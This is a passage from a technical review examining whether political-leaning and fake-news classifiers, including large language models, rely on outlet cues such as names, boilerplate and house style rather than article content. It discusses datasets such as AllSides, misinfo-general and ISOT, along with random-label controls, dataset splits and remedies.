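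The reliability models of Zhou and colleagues held up much better on new outlets, where RoBERTa still scored about 80% and chance was 50%. The choice of articles may explain part of the difference. AllSides shows each story from several sides, so topic is a poor clue to an article's leaning, whereas it is a good clue that an article comes from a conspiracy site.

Each of Baly and colleagues' scores comes from a single training run, and the test covers only 12 outlets. The random split also had about 17% more training articles, though that is unlikely to explain a drop of 43 points.

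In a side experiment, the researchers trained BERT to name an article's outlet instead of its leaning, after deleting the names of outlets and authors. It picked the right outlet out of 73 for 80.12% of articles, while always naming the most frequent outlet would score 10.21%. Like the 95% that Zhou and colleagues obtained with random labels, this result comes from a separately trained model, so it shows only that a model can learn the cues.

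### Training against the outlet

Adversarial adaptation, the method in the fourth column of the table, tries to remove information about the outlet while a model learns the leaning. The encoder, the part of the network that turns an article into a list of numbers, feeds two classifiers. One predicts the leaning and the other predicts the outlet. Each has a loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. Training adjusts the encoder to minimise

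leaning loss − λ × outlet loss

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's score improves when the outlet classifier predicts badly. The outlet classifier is also being trained to predict well, so the encoder has to make the outlet harder to detect. λ sets the weight of the outlet term. Baly and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 and got the best results with 0.7.

Predicting the leaning conflicts with removing information about the outlet when the outlet almost determines the leaning. An encoding that shows an article is left-leaning also rules out most of the outlets with other labels, so the encoder can't remove everything about the outlet.

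The triplet loss takes a different route. Before the main training, the encoder processes articles in threes: an anchor *a*, an article *p* with the same leaning from a different outlet, and an article *n* with a different leaning from the same outlet as the anchor. If D is the distance between two encoded articles and ε a small margin, the loss is

max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

The loss reaches zero once the anchor is closer to *p* than to *n* by at least the margin. The encoder therefore has to group articles by leaning rather than by outlet. All three articles share a topic, so topic has little effect on the distances.

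This method works only if some outlets publish articles with different labels. Each of the 35,017 triplets needs at least one of the 1,080 articles whose labels differ from their outlet's, either as its anchor or as *n*, so the encoder was trained on the same few exceptions many times.

BERT's accuracy on new outlets rose by about 9 points with adversarial adaptation and by about 15, to 51.41%, with the triplet loss. Both methods evidently helped BERT learn something that applies to new outlets, but 51.41% is less than 10 points above the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. Baly and colleagues did not report whether a classifier could still recover the outlet from the adapted encoder.

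A classifier that did not use the article text scored higher than any of these. Baly and colleagues averaged the Twitter profiles of up to 1,000 followers of each outlet and trained a simple classifier on the result, which scored 62.69% on the new outlets. When labels mostly follow the outlet, a description of its followers is more useful for predicting them than the article. Adding BERT with the triplet loss raised the score to 72.00%.

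### Sentences that give the outlet away

In *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025) identified the specific source cues. They removed duplicates and very long or very short articles from Baly and colleagues' dataset, leaving 27,327 articles: 9,315 from the left, 7,207 from the center and 10,805 from the right.

To find the cues, they first trained a network to name the outlet, using the 24 outlets with at least 100 articles, and it was 84% accurate. For each article, they calculated how strongly each sentence pushed the network towards the outlet, deleted the strongest sentence and ran the network again. They repeated this until the network gave the outlet a probability below 10%. They then grouped each outlet's deleted sentences by similarity, which produced an average of 17.6 groups per outlet.

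Some cues were complete sentences. Politico articles contained "You can unsubscribe at any time", and New York Times articles included a newsletter form's request for readers to prove they were not robots. Others were templates with a changing part, such as NPR's "Update at" followed by a time, or the city name that opens most USA Today articles. The rest were habits within ordinary sentences. Fox News often used a double dash, and NPR often capitalised prepositions such as "On" and "To".

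The New York Times and the Washington Times both used "Mr." far more than other outlets. The dataset labels one left and the other right, so "Mr." helps a model narrow down the outlet but is little use for predicting its leaning unless the model combines it with another cue.

A short program can delete the fixed sentences and templates, but according to Chun and colleagues, earlier studies of political leaning had not done even that.

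### Looking for the outlet in the frozen layers

Chun and colleagues then trained six networks to predict political leaning, all of kinds used for this task in earlier research. They split the articles at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They then froze each trained network, replaced its last layer with a new one and trained only that layer to predict the outlet. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

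| Network | Leaning | Outlet, from the frozen layers |
|---|---|---|
| HLSTM | 78 | 54 |
| HAN | 83 | 60 |
| GNN | 82 | 55 |
| Transformer | 78 | 64 |
| BERT | 83 | 73 |
| RoBERTa | 87 | 78 |

An article's leaning narrows down its outlet, but not nearly enough to produce these scores. If the 24 larger outlets were all the same size, a model given only each article's leaning would name the right outlet 12.5% of the time. The frozen layers clearly contain much more information about the source than its leaning.

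Chun and colleagues conclude that the networks use this information to predict leaning. To support that conclusion, they would first need to show that the networks learned this information from training on leaning. RoBERTa was trained on a large body of text before it was trained on these labels, and may already have represented style and boilerplate well enough to identify many outlets. The GNN and Transformer networks even took their sentence representations from a copy of RoBERTa that was never trained on leaning.

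The outlet test lacks a comparison with an encoder that has not been trained on leaning. Selectivity makes a similar comparison, between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on random labels. Suppose the test identified the correct outlet for 60% of articles when run on the original RoBERTa. Training on leaning would then have added 18 points, which would suggest that information about the source was useful for the task. If the figure for the original were 85%, training would have removed some of that information. For a network with no earlier training, the comparison could use a copy with random parameters, since even an untrained network can preserve a good deal of information about its input.

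Such a comparison would still not prove that the last layer of the leaning model uses the information in the earlier layers. To test that, researchers have to change the source cue and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Adding one sentence

Chun and colleagues tested for source cues by placing a single sentence at the start of an article. They took cues from the three largest outlets of each leaning and added each cue to 500 test articles. Adding a Politico newsletter notice doesn't change an article's politics, so a model that relied on the content would give the same answer with or without it.

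The predicted leaning flipped in 62% of cases for BERT, 57% for RoBERTa, 53% for GNN, and about 37% on average for the other three networks. These flips are direct evidence that source cues can determine a gold-trained model's answer, because the model and the rest of the article stayed the same.

However, the averages cover only about 210 of the 1,934 sentences tested. Chun and colleagues counted only the half of the 252 fixed sentences and templates that flipped the most predictions, and only the top 5% of the 1,682 sentences with stylistic habits.

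The published figures give a lower bound on the flip rate for the full set. For the more effective half of the fixed sentences and templates, RoBERTa's flip rate averaged about 50% over the nine outlets, so the average for all of them was at least about 25%, even if the other half never changed an answer. The top 5% of the stylistic sentences had a flip rate of about 65%, which gives a lower bound of only about 3% for the whole group.

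The fixed sentences, such as an offer to unsubscribe, are also clearer evidence that a model recognises the source, because they express no political view. A stylistic sentence from Townhall, a conservative site, contains a habit of punctuation or wording but may also express a conservative view, and the model is meant to respond to that view.

Chun and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary sentences. Some articles may be so close to the boundary between two labels that any unexpected opening changes the classifier's answer. Researchers could measure how often this happens by adding a neutral sentence of similar length, then subtract that rate from the rate for source cues.

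Flip rates varied widely between outlets. Fixed cues from Politico flipped 83% of RoBERTa's predictions, while those from The Hill flipped 12%. Chun and colleagues attribute this to frequency, because one Politico cue appeared in about 250 articles and one from The Hill in about 50. The Hill's stylistic sentences had a much larger effect than its fixed cues, and the top 5% of these sentences changed nearly all of BERT's predictions.

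The test measures how adding a cue can change a model's predictions. To learn how much the model relies on cues in unaltered articles, researchers would have to delete them and count how many predictions change. An article may contain so many cues, or such clear political content, that deleting one sentence doesn't change the prediction.

### The price of removing the cues

Chun and colleagues also tried adversarial adaptation. Averaged over all outlets in their table, its flip rate was about 36%, compared with 35% for plain HAN, the network on which they built their own remedy, although they describe the method's flip rates as comparatively low. Adversarial adaptation lowered the rate for cues from left-leaning outlets from under 30% to about 17%, but raised it for center outlets from 45% to nearly 60%.

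Their own method filters sentences before the leaning classifier receives them. One component scores each sentence by how much it helps predict the leaning, and passes on the top 40%. An outlet classifier is trained alongside it, and the component lowers the scores of sentences that help identify the outlet. The outlet classifier does not receive the 40% of sentences most useful to it, because it would otherwise rely on a few obvious cues and never learn the others.

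A stricter version adds a penalty to remove any benefit from using the outlet cue. When the outlet classifier identifies the outlet from the selected sentences with at least 80% confidence, the leaning classifier has to give all three labels equal probability for that article.

With the filter alone, added cues flipped only 2% to 18% of predictions, depending on the outlet and the type of cue. Accuracy in predicting leaning fell from about 80% to 67.6%, or to 63% with the extra penalty. Adversarial adaptation alone scored 62.7%. After filtering, a new layer could still identify the outlet for 45% of articles, or 40% with the penalty, so a good deal of information about the source remained.

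Part of the lost accuracy may come from a difference in training rather than the removal of cues. The original networks trained until their accuracy, apparently measured on the test articles, stopped improving. The filtered models trained for a fixed number of rounds, which gives the originals a small advantage. Chun and colleagues also acknowledge that their filter removes every source cue, including those that carry real information about an article's leaning.

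It is also unclear how concerning a score of 65% is. The test articles come from the same outlets as the training articles, and nearly all of them have their outlet's label, so the test favours a model that recognises outlets. The filtered model might be better or worse than RoBERTa at judging leaning, and only a test on individually labelled articles, or at least on articles from new outlets, could show which.

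### How much an outlet's label says about an article

The 3% mismatch in the AllSides data makes an outlet's label look like an excellent guide to the leaning of its articles. *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result when people rated articles without knowing the source.

The researchers collected about a million articles on politics and public affairs that roughly 100 leading American outlets published in 2019. Two raters with graduate degrees independently scored 3,759 of these on a seven-point scale from very left-wing to very right-wing, seeing only the title and text. When they disagreed about an article's direction, a research assistant gave a third opinion. The raters later scored another 800 articles from outlets with few ratings.

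Braghieri and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in slant lies between outlets and how much lies between articles from the same outlet. Errors in the ratings complicate this, because they look like differences between articles. If *s* is an article's true slant and each rater adds an error of their own, the two ratings are

r₁ = s + e₁ and r₂ = s + e₂

When the errors are independent, the covariance of the two ratings (how much they vary together) equals the variance of *s* alone. The researchers used this to remove the errors from the total before dividing it up.

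After this correction, differences between outlets accounted for 30% of the variation in article slant, and the rest was within outlets. Even an outlet's exact average slant would therefore correlate with the slant of its single articles at only about 0.55, the square root of 0.30.

Articles from The New York Times and Fox News, for example, overlap in political leaning. The Times's average was 0.88 points further left than Fox's, but at least half of the articles at each outlet were neutral or leaned the opposite way from the outlet's average. Many of the extreme articles were opinion pieces. Of all opinion pieces, 43% were at least two points from the middle, compared with 2% of other articles.

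The correction assumes that the raters made their errors independently. If both misjudged an article in the same way, the method counts their shared error as real slant, which could make the 70% too high. Both raters described themselves as weakly liberal. However, a language model trained on their ratings produced scores that correlated at 0.83 with those of Ad Fontes Media, a rating company whose panels include someone from the left, the center and the right.

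AllSides may show so much more agreement for several reasons. It assigns both the outlet's label and the article's, and its three broad labels hide differences that a seven-point scale records. It also chooses articles to represent each side of a story, while Braghieri and colleagues included almost everything the outlets published about politics.

If 70% of the variation is within outlets, many articles do not match their outlet's label, so a model that judged every article correctly could easily score lower than one that only recognised outlets.

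Braghieri and colleagues avoided the problem in their own classifier. They trained it on the raters' scores for single articles, replaced the outlet's name with a placeholder and used a language model to strip out copyright notices, advertisements and other boilerplate. On articles outside the training set, its scores correlated with the raters' average at 0.76. Because the raters themselves made errors, the highest achievable correlation was about 0.91.

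### Language models that never trained on the labels

A large language model such as GPT-4o can classify an article's political leaning from a prompt that includes it, without any training on the dataset. The usual random-label control does not apply, because there is no training to repeat with random labels.

The model can still rely on the source. Its original training text included what people write about outlets such as Fox News and the Guardian, so an outlet's name alone can suggest a leaning. Researchers test for this by removing or changing the name and leaving the article as it is.

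Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked GPT-4o to identify the political leaning of articles from AllSides. It was correct for 50% of them when given only the title, 88% when given only the outlet's name, and 74% when given both. Adding the title lowered the score because it sometimes led the model to choose a different leaning from the outlet's, which was nearly always the gold label.

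Items whose leaning differs from their outlet's are more revealing. Haroon and colleagues found 21 YouTube videos labelled liberal or neutral that came from conservative channels. GPT-4o classified 45% of them correctly from the title, but none when the prompt also named the channel. For 40 non-liberal videos from liberal channels, accuracy was 63% without the channel name and 66% with it. These samples are too small to tell whether the difference between liberal and conservative channels is real.

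Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, using 2,680 short passages from 2024, drawn from 169 outlets. They left out the center category, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Text only | Text and outlet's name | Outlet's name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.63 | 95.06 | 99.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.31 | 79.13 | 97.69 |
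| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.57 | 68.13 | 96.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.51 | 72.10 | 92.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.35 | 60.71 | 81.34 |

All five models did best when they had no article to read. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models recognise outlets' leanings almost perfectly but struggle to infer leaning from text. Their labels support only the first claim. Each passage is labelled with its outlet's rating, so the last column measures how well a model knows the AllSides ratings. Braghieri and colleagues' results suggest that some passages don't lean the way their outlet does, which may partly explain the low scores for text.

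### Swapping the names

Dai and colleagues' main experiment does not depend on labels for single articles in the same way. They gave a model a question with two passages about the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and asked for an answer with citations. Their index is

(left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100%

The five models scored between 4.97% and 10.64%. In other words, between 52.5% and 55.3% of their citations went to the left-leaning outlet.

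The researchers then deleted the outlets' names and, in another run, swapped them between the two passages. If the text contributes *t* to the index and the name contributes *n*, the index should be roughly t + n with the original names, t without names and t − n with swapped names. The results were close to this. Removing the names reduced the index considerably, and swapping them reduced it by about the same amount again. A slight preference for the left-leaning passage remained without names, so the text also had some effect.

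Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found a similar pattern with twelve models and 3,855 news events. For each event, a model had to choose between a left-leaning, a center and a right-leaning article. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and center outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names. When Khan and colleagues put those names on right-leaning articles, the models chose those articles more often.

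Khan and colleagues added an instruction not to favour any source. This changed little and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centre articles. Dai and colleagues tried two such instructions, and the preference for left-leaning outlets grew in nearly all cases.

Both experiments measure which articles a model selects or cites. A model can favour a trusted outlet without misjudging an article's leaning, so the outlet's effect on classification needs a separate test.

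### One article under nine names

Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, ran that test. They asked models for the political leaning of 4,500 articles from Baly and colleagues' dataset, first without an outlet name and then with each of nine outlet names, three from each leaning. They coded the answers as −1 for left, 0 for center and 1 for right, and subtracted the answer without a name from the answer with one. Since the article is the same each time, the calculation doesn't use its gold label.

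They summarise the results in two numbers between 0 and 1. Absolute sensitivity measures how large the changes are in either direction. Agreement coherence measures how often they go the expected way: left for left-leaning names, right for right-leaning names and almost nowhere for center names. The combined score is

√((sensitivity² + coherence²) ÷ 2)

| Model | Sensitivity | Coherence | Combined score |
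|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.439 | 0.605 | 0.529 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.479 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.426 | 0.525 | 0.478 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.468 | 0.482 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.266 | 0.532 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.387 |

All six models changed their answers when only the name changed, usually in the expected direction. A model that ignored names completely would still get a combined score of about 0.24, because its answers would correctly stay the same for center names, which gives a coherence of one third. The scores in the table are therefore better compared with 0.24 than with 0.

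Park and Kim repeated the test on 1,273 individually labelled articles from the 2019 competition. Names affected the answers more often when the article was not strongly partisan. A model apparently relies on the name when the text contains little evidence of political leaning.

The models also responded to outlets that do not exist. Park and Kim assembled some names, such as Millennial Times, from parts of real ones and asked GPT-4.1 to invent others. Assembled names meant to sound right-wing moved Qwen's answers an average of 0.445 to the right, and those meant to sound left-wing moved them 0.280 to the left. Part of the effect therefore comes from the words in a name rather than knowledge about the outlet. However, the right-wing names GPT-4.1 invented had almost no effect on Phi-4.

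Park and Kim reduced the effect by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the prompt repeatedly until the score on ten articles was low enough. Qwen's combined score fell from 0.529 to 0.279. They write that Qwen had become insensitive to names, but its reported sensitivity fell only from 0.439 to 0.385, while coherence dropped from 0.605 to 0.088. If these figures are correct, Qwen still changed its answers almost as much, but no longer in a consistent direction. The description would fit if the paper had swapped the two final figures. The same prompt worked more clearly on Gemma, whose sensitivity fell from 0.479 to 0.178.

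### What remains when the name is gone

Deleting the source's name does not guarantee that a language model classifies an article by its content alone. The text may still contain a newsletter notice or a familiar turn of phrase, and the article may have been in the model's original training data. Dai and colleagues used articles from 2024 to make that overlap less likely. This precaution is weaker for Qwen 2.5, since Khan and colleagues list September 2024 as the end of its training data.

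The form of a source's name also matters. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 Nano selected the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle. A test that removes the name from the top of an article but leaves a web address or handle in the text may therefore remove only part of the cue.

Researchers can check whether a model recognises the source by giving it an article without the outlet's name and asking which outlet published it. If the model often answers correctly, they can compare its judgements of political leaning on the articles it identified with those on the articles it could not. They would have to repeat the check for each new model. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones generally responded more strongly to names.

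## Two news corpora: hundreds of publishers, and one newswire against the rest

The number of outlets in a dataset affects how easily a model can recognise them and whether a random-label control can show that it does. Misinfo-general (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) has articles from 488 outlets, while in the ISOT Fake News dataset every article labelled "real" comes from one news agency, Reuters.

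### Six ways to divide the articles

Misinformation changes faster than moderators can label it, so a detector usually has to classify articles unlike those in its training data. Verhoeven and colleagues designed misinfo-general to measure how well models do this. They consider changes in time, event, topic, outlet, political leaning and type of misinformation. In a split by topic, for example, the test articles cover topics missing from the training data. The split by outlet is outlet-disjoint.

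The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP and TN be the numbers of unreliable and reliable articles that the model classifies correctly. FP is the number of reliable articles it calls unreliable, and FN is the number of unreliable articles it calls reliable. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect model has an MCC of 1, guessing gives about 0, and a model that is always wrong has an MCC of −1. A model that always gives the more common answer can be highly accurate, but its MCC is 0 by convention. When the two labels are equally common and the model makes equally many errors on each, MCC equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so a loss of 0.1 MCC is a loss of five percentage points of accuracy.

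### Naming an outlet and recalling its label

To test whether source recognition could explain their results, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a model to predict the outlets' names instead of the reliability labels. It scored an MCC of 0.18, a micro F1 of 0.14 and a macro F1 of 0.04.

Micro F1 pools all articles and equals accuracy when a model gives exactly one answer per article, so the model named the right outlet about 14% of the time. Macro F1 gives every outlet equal weight, so a value of 0.04 means the model hardly ever recognised most outlets.

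Random guessing among 488 outlets would be right 0.2% of the time, so the model had learned something. It still did far worse than the BERT model of Baly and colleagues, which named the right outlet out of 73 for 80% of articles. A longer list gives a model more outlets to confuse. Verhoeven and colleagues also kept the encoder frozen and trained only the layers that turn its output into an answer. The low score may reflect what those layers could extract from a fixed encoding, and a fully trained network might tell the outlets apart much better.

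The scores contain another hint that the model learned the naming task poorly. With hundreds of outlets, MCC is normally close to accuracy, but here MCC is 0.18 and accuracy is 0.14. Under the standard formulas, that can happen only if the model gave about 30% or more of its answers to a single outlet, or if a few outlets supplied much of the data.

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that recognising outlets cannot entirely explain performance on the reliability task. The naming test is weak support for this, because naming an outlet is much harder than using source cues to classify reliability. A classifier that relies on those cues only has to match the habits it detects to one of two labels.

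Suppose five health websites write so much alike that a model cannot tell them apart, but can always tell them from every other outlet. All five have the gold label "unreliable" and publish the same number of articles. The table gives the model's highest possible expected accuracy on their articles.

| Task | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Name the outlet | 20% |
| Predict a per-outlet random label | 69% |
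| Predict the gold label | 100% |

In all three tasks, the model uses only the style that the five sites share. To name the outlet, it has to guess one of the five, so it scores 20%. If a coin toss decides each site's random label, the model does best by always giving the label that most of the five received, which is correct for 3.44 of them on average. All five have the same gold label, so the model can score perfectly on reliability by always giving that label.

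Verhoeven and colleagues did not test random labels assigned per outlet, which would have been the matching control because they keep the number of labels at two. Their naming result gives only a rough lower estimate of the accuracy a model would reach on such labels. A model that named the right outlet for 14% of articles, and looked up the random label of each outlet it named, would be right about those articles and about half of the others, or 57% in total. A model trained directly on the random labels could score well above that, as the five health sites illustrate. Zhou and colleagues found 95% with full-text RoBERTa, but they trained on a smaller set of outlets, so their figure does not predict the result for misinfo-general either.

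### From hundreds of outlets to two

Scores on new outlets are better evidence for Verhoeven and colleagues' conclusion. Their model lost only about 0.1 MCC on outlets missing from the training data, and they also ran a separate experiment that left outlets out of training. Success on these outlets cannot come from recalled labels, but it may come from shared style or topic, as with Zhou and colleagues' models.

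The loss is small compared with earlier results. Zhou and colleagues' full-text RoBERTa dropped from about 97% to 80% on new outlets, a loss of roughly 0.33 MCC if the errors were evenly spread. More outlets probably help, because a habit of one outlet among hundreds explains far fewer labels than a feature common to fifty outlets. The frozen encoder may also have limited how much the model could learn about any single outlet.

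Verhoeven and colleagues tested the effect of the number of outlets more directly by restricting the data to the largest ones. When they kept only the largest outlet in each class, the loss grew to about 0.5 MCC, which would be 25 percentage points of accuracy if labels and errors were balanced.

With one outlet per label, every habit that distinguishes the two outlets also predicts the label perfectly, so training does not favour features that other outlets share. Some of the loss could also come from the smaller number of articles and the narrower range of topics. Training on equally many articles from a wide range of outlets would separate these explanations.

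A random-label control can't help when there are only two outlets, because every shuffle either restores the gold labels or reverses them. The ISOT dataset has almost the same problem, even though it has more than two outlets.

### A dataset with one source of real news

The collection from the ISOT research lab at the University of Victoria in Canada contains 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones. Kishi and colleagues state that all the real articles come from Reuters, while the fake ones come from several online outlets. The lab misleadingly describes the real articles as coming from "different legitimate news sites", and says the rest come from sites that fact-checkers at PolitiFact flagged as unreliable.

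Studies regularly report accuracy above 99% on this dataset. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) investigated where such scores come from. Most of the experiments used logistic regression on the frequencies of words and two-word phrases. The score is F1 for the fake articles.

Each article has a subject field. Real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake articles have one of six others, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east". A model that received only this field scored a perfect 1.000.

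A study that includes the subject field therefore measures nothing about the text. Removing the field leaves most of the problem in place, because a classifier can also identify the source from the text. Reuters articles usually open with a city and the agency's name in brackets. That name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The table shows the results after Verma removed the name and duplicate articles.

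| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and text, unaltered | 0.9935 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Opening dateline and agency's name removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicates, dateline and name all removed | 0.9814 |

Removing all the obvious cues lowered the score by only 1.21 points, but the gap to a perfect score nearly tripled, from 0.65 to 1.86 points. The cues therefore mattered for the few articles that were hard to classify, though almost all the rest could be classified without them.

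Verma then looked for what the model was using instead. The words that counted most towards "real" included "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox", a heading for Reuters background pieces. Those that counted towards "fake" included "video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from how websites embed pictures and film. The model still had an F1 of 0.9263 after the 1,000 most heavily weighted words were deleted. The cues are therefore spread across the whole style of the articles, and banning a list of words is unlikely to remove them.

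The model also learned quickly, scoring 0.9334 with 543 training articles, 2% of the total. Verma regards this as a sign that the task needs no real judgement of truth. Fast learning alone would not prove that, since some real differences in content are also easy to learn, but the heavily weighted words support Verma's interpretation.

A classifier can easily separate one news agency from other sources, even when the task doesn't involve judging truth. McRae (2025), in *Southern Newswires*, trained BERT models to identify American agency copy in newspapers from 1960 to 1975. Each model separated one agency from all other sources using only the headline, the byline and the first 100 characters, with F1 scores of 0.9925 for the Associated Press, 0.9999 for United Press International and 0.9876 for the Newspaper Enterprise Association. Bylines and opening lines often name the agency, so these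 scores are most comparable to Verma's result on unaltered text. They show that we should expect a score of 0.99 from source recognition alone.

### Articles in both the training and the test data

The ISOT dataset contains 6,251 duplicate texts, 6,026 of them in the fake class. When Verma divided the articles at random without removing the duplicates, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training data.

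Verma concludes that about a fifth of the test score reflects memorised text. The effect appears much smaller in the table, where removing the duplicates lowered F1 by only 0.70 points. A model that recognises the style of fake articles would have classified nearly all of the copies correctly without memorising them.

The same share of duplicates would do more damage on a difficult task. Suppose a model classifies 70% of new articles correctly and all the copies. Its measured accuracy would be

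0.194 × 100% + 0.806 × 70% ≈ 76%

About six points of that would come from memorising. The distortion is therefore smallest on a dataset such as ISOT, where the score is already close to its limit. A small drop after removing duplicates from such a dataset does not show that duplicates are harmless in others.

Verma's method converts the texts to lower case, removes punctuation, and then finds only exact copies, so edited versions of a story count as separate articles. The real overlap between training and test data is probably larger than 19.4%, and some of it may remain in the cleaned dataset.

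### Splits that keep the newswire on both sides

A stricter split can expose source recognition only if it separates the sources. Verma first tried a split by date, training on earlier articles and testing on later ones. The best linear model's average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964. Reuters kept the same house style throughout, so a model that recognises the agency would pass this test easily.

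In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) reviewed 75 datasets and flagged ISOT because an article's date alone predicted its label too well. This is compatible with Verma's finding. Thibault and colleagues gave their model only the date, and it could predict labels from dates because the real and fake articles come from partly different periods. Verma gave the model only text and restricted the test to a period with both kinds of article. Thibault and colleagues also flagged ISOT because a model using only the 40 most frequent words could predict the labels.

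Verma's other split used different subjects for training and testing. The model was trained on Reuters articles about American politics and three of the fake subjects, then tested on Reuters world news and the other three. Average precision fell to 0.9475, and F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Much of the fall in F1 occurred because only 11.9% of the test articles were fake, compared with 46.1% in the random split. When Verma restored the original mix by sampling, F1 was 0.9427.

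DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9993, but much worse on the split by subject. There its average precision fell to 0.8711, and its F1 fell to 0.2592 because it labelled almost everything "fake". Its score on held-out articles from the training subjects was 0.9995, so the usual check during training would not have revealed the problem. The pattern was similar in all five runs with different random starting points.

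Verma argues that the larger model learned the source's style more precisely and so failed when that style stopped being useful. The design does not support this explanation well, because the real articles on both sides of the split came from Reuters. A model that had learned Reuters' general style should have recognised its world news. DistilBERT apparently learned something narrower, such as the combination of Reuters style and American politics. It still ranked most Reuters articles below most fake ones, with an AUC of 0.9654, but its threshold for separating them was in the wrong place.

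An outlet-disjoint split is impossible on this dataset because all the real articles come from Reuters. They would all have to go in either the training data or the test data, leaving none in the other.

### Testing on other collections

Researchers can avoid this obstacle by testing the model on a different dataset. Verma used LIAR, a collection of short political statements that PolitiFact had checked one by one. Its test set has 1,267 statements. The table gives the results for models trained on the cleaned ISOT articles.

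| Model | AUC on LIAR |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5398 |
| Best linear model | 0.5617 |
| DistilBERT | 0.5691 |

Guessing gives 0.5. None of the three was as accurate as a model that always answers "real", which would be right 56.35% of the time. What the models learned from ISOT was of almost no use on LIAR.

Verma calls this the decisive test, but the two datasets differ in more than their sources. The average LIAR statement has 18 words, and the average ISOT article has 415. A model that had learned a real mark of careful reporting, such as attributing claims to named officials, would find little of it in a single sentence. LIAR is also hard for any model. Thibault and colleagues judged that more than a quarter of its statements may be impossible to check because they leave out too much context. In their tests, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 50.7% on LIAR without web search and 44.8%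 with it.

Kishi and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with full articles. Their BERT model, trained on ISOT, had a macro F1 of 0.999 on other ISOT articles. It scored 0.354 on articles from a 2018 competition on the data-science website Kaggle and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet.

These scores are lower than guessing would give, which can happen when a model gives nearly every article the same label. If a model gives every article the same label and is right for a share *a* of them, its F1 is 2a/(1 + a) for that label and 0 for the other, so its macro F1 is a/(1 + a). The model was 54.8% accurate on the Kaggle articles. For a = 0.548, the formula gives 0.354, exactly the reported score, so the model must have given nearly all of those articles the same label.

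About three quarters of the articles in FakeNewsNet are real, and the classifier's accuracy on them all was 28.5%, so it must have labelled most of the real articles "fake". A classifier that had learned to label anything unlike Reuters copy as fake would be expected to do this. The scores do not prove that it follows this rule, since unfamiliar topics such as celebrity news could have the same effect, but they are more consistent with the rule than with poor judgement of truth, which would produce errors in both directions.

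Training on many outlets gave very different results. BERT trained on the outlet-level labels of NELA-GT-2019, which has 261 outlets before mixed and unlabelled ones are excluded, scored 0.671 on the Kaggle articles and 0.961 on ISOT. This model also had about ten times as many training articles as the ISOT model, so the number of outlets is not the only possible reason for the difference. Its ISOT score is weak evidence that it could judge truth, because style alone easily separates the two halves of ISOT.

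### Why shuffling the labels cannot help

A random-label control on ISOT can't measure how much of the 0.98 comes from recognising the source, because Reuters makes up too much of the corpus.

The dataset has 44,898 articles, so two equally common labels would cover 22,449 each. Per-outlet random labels give all 21,417 Reuters articles the same label, which leaves room under that label for only 1,032 articles from other outlets, about 4% of the fake ones. The other 96% must get the opposite label. Any balanced relabelling therefore separates Reuters from nearly everything else, which is the original task with the label names either kept or swapped. With duplicates removed, Reuters supplies about 54% of the articles, and the most balanced labelling possible is the original split.

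A model trained on such labels would score about as high as one trained on the gold labels, so selectivity would be close to zero. This would happen whether the model recognised the agency or could check every claim. If all Reuters articles are true and all the others false, both kinds of model give the same answer to every article, and no score computed on this dataset can distinguish them.

Researchers could give up the balance and choose each outlet's label by coin toss. Reuters might then share the label "real" with about half of the fake sites. To score well, a model would have to tell the fake sites from one another, which it never has to do with the gold labels. The published dataset also does not record which site each fake article came from, and subjects such as "politics" are only a rough substitute.

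Verma shuffled the labels article by article to check the program and obtained an AUC of 0.4974. Chance performance is expected with per-article random labels, and this result does not show whether the model recognises Reuters.

Researchers could still alter the articles, for example by adding a Reuters dateline to fake ones and counting how many of the model's answers change, as Chun and colleagues did with cues for political leaning. This would show whether the model uses the dateline, but not whether it uses the rest of Reuters' style, which is spread too widely through the text to add in one sentence.

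The more fundamental remedy is to collect articles with different gold labels from the same outlet. Verma suggests using articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected, or pairing true and false articles from one outlet on the same topic. Recognising the outlet would then no longer reveal the label. Retracted articles would need careful preparation, because a classifier could learn the label from a correction notice at the top, or from any habit of the reporters whose work the outlet retracts most often.

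## How to run the control and read its result

A random-label control shuffles labels among outlets, so it needs more outlets than ISOT has. The steps below use an invented dataset of 40 outlets, 20 reliable and 20 unreliable, with 100 articles from each outlet.

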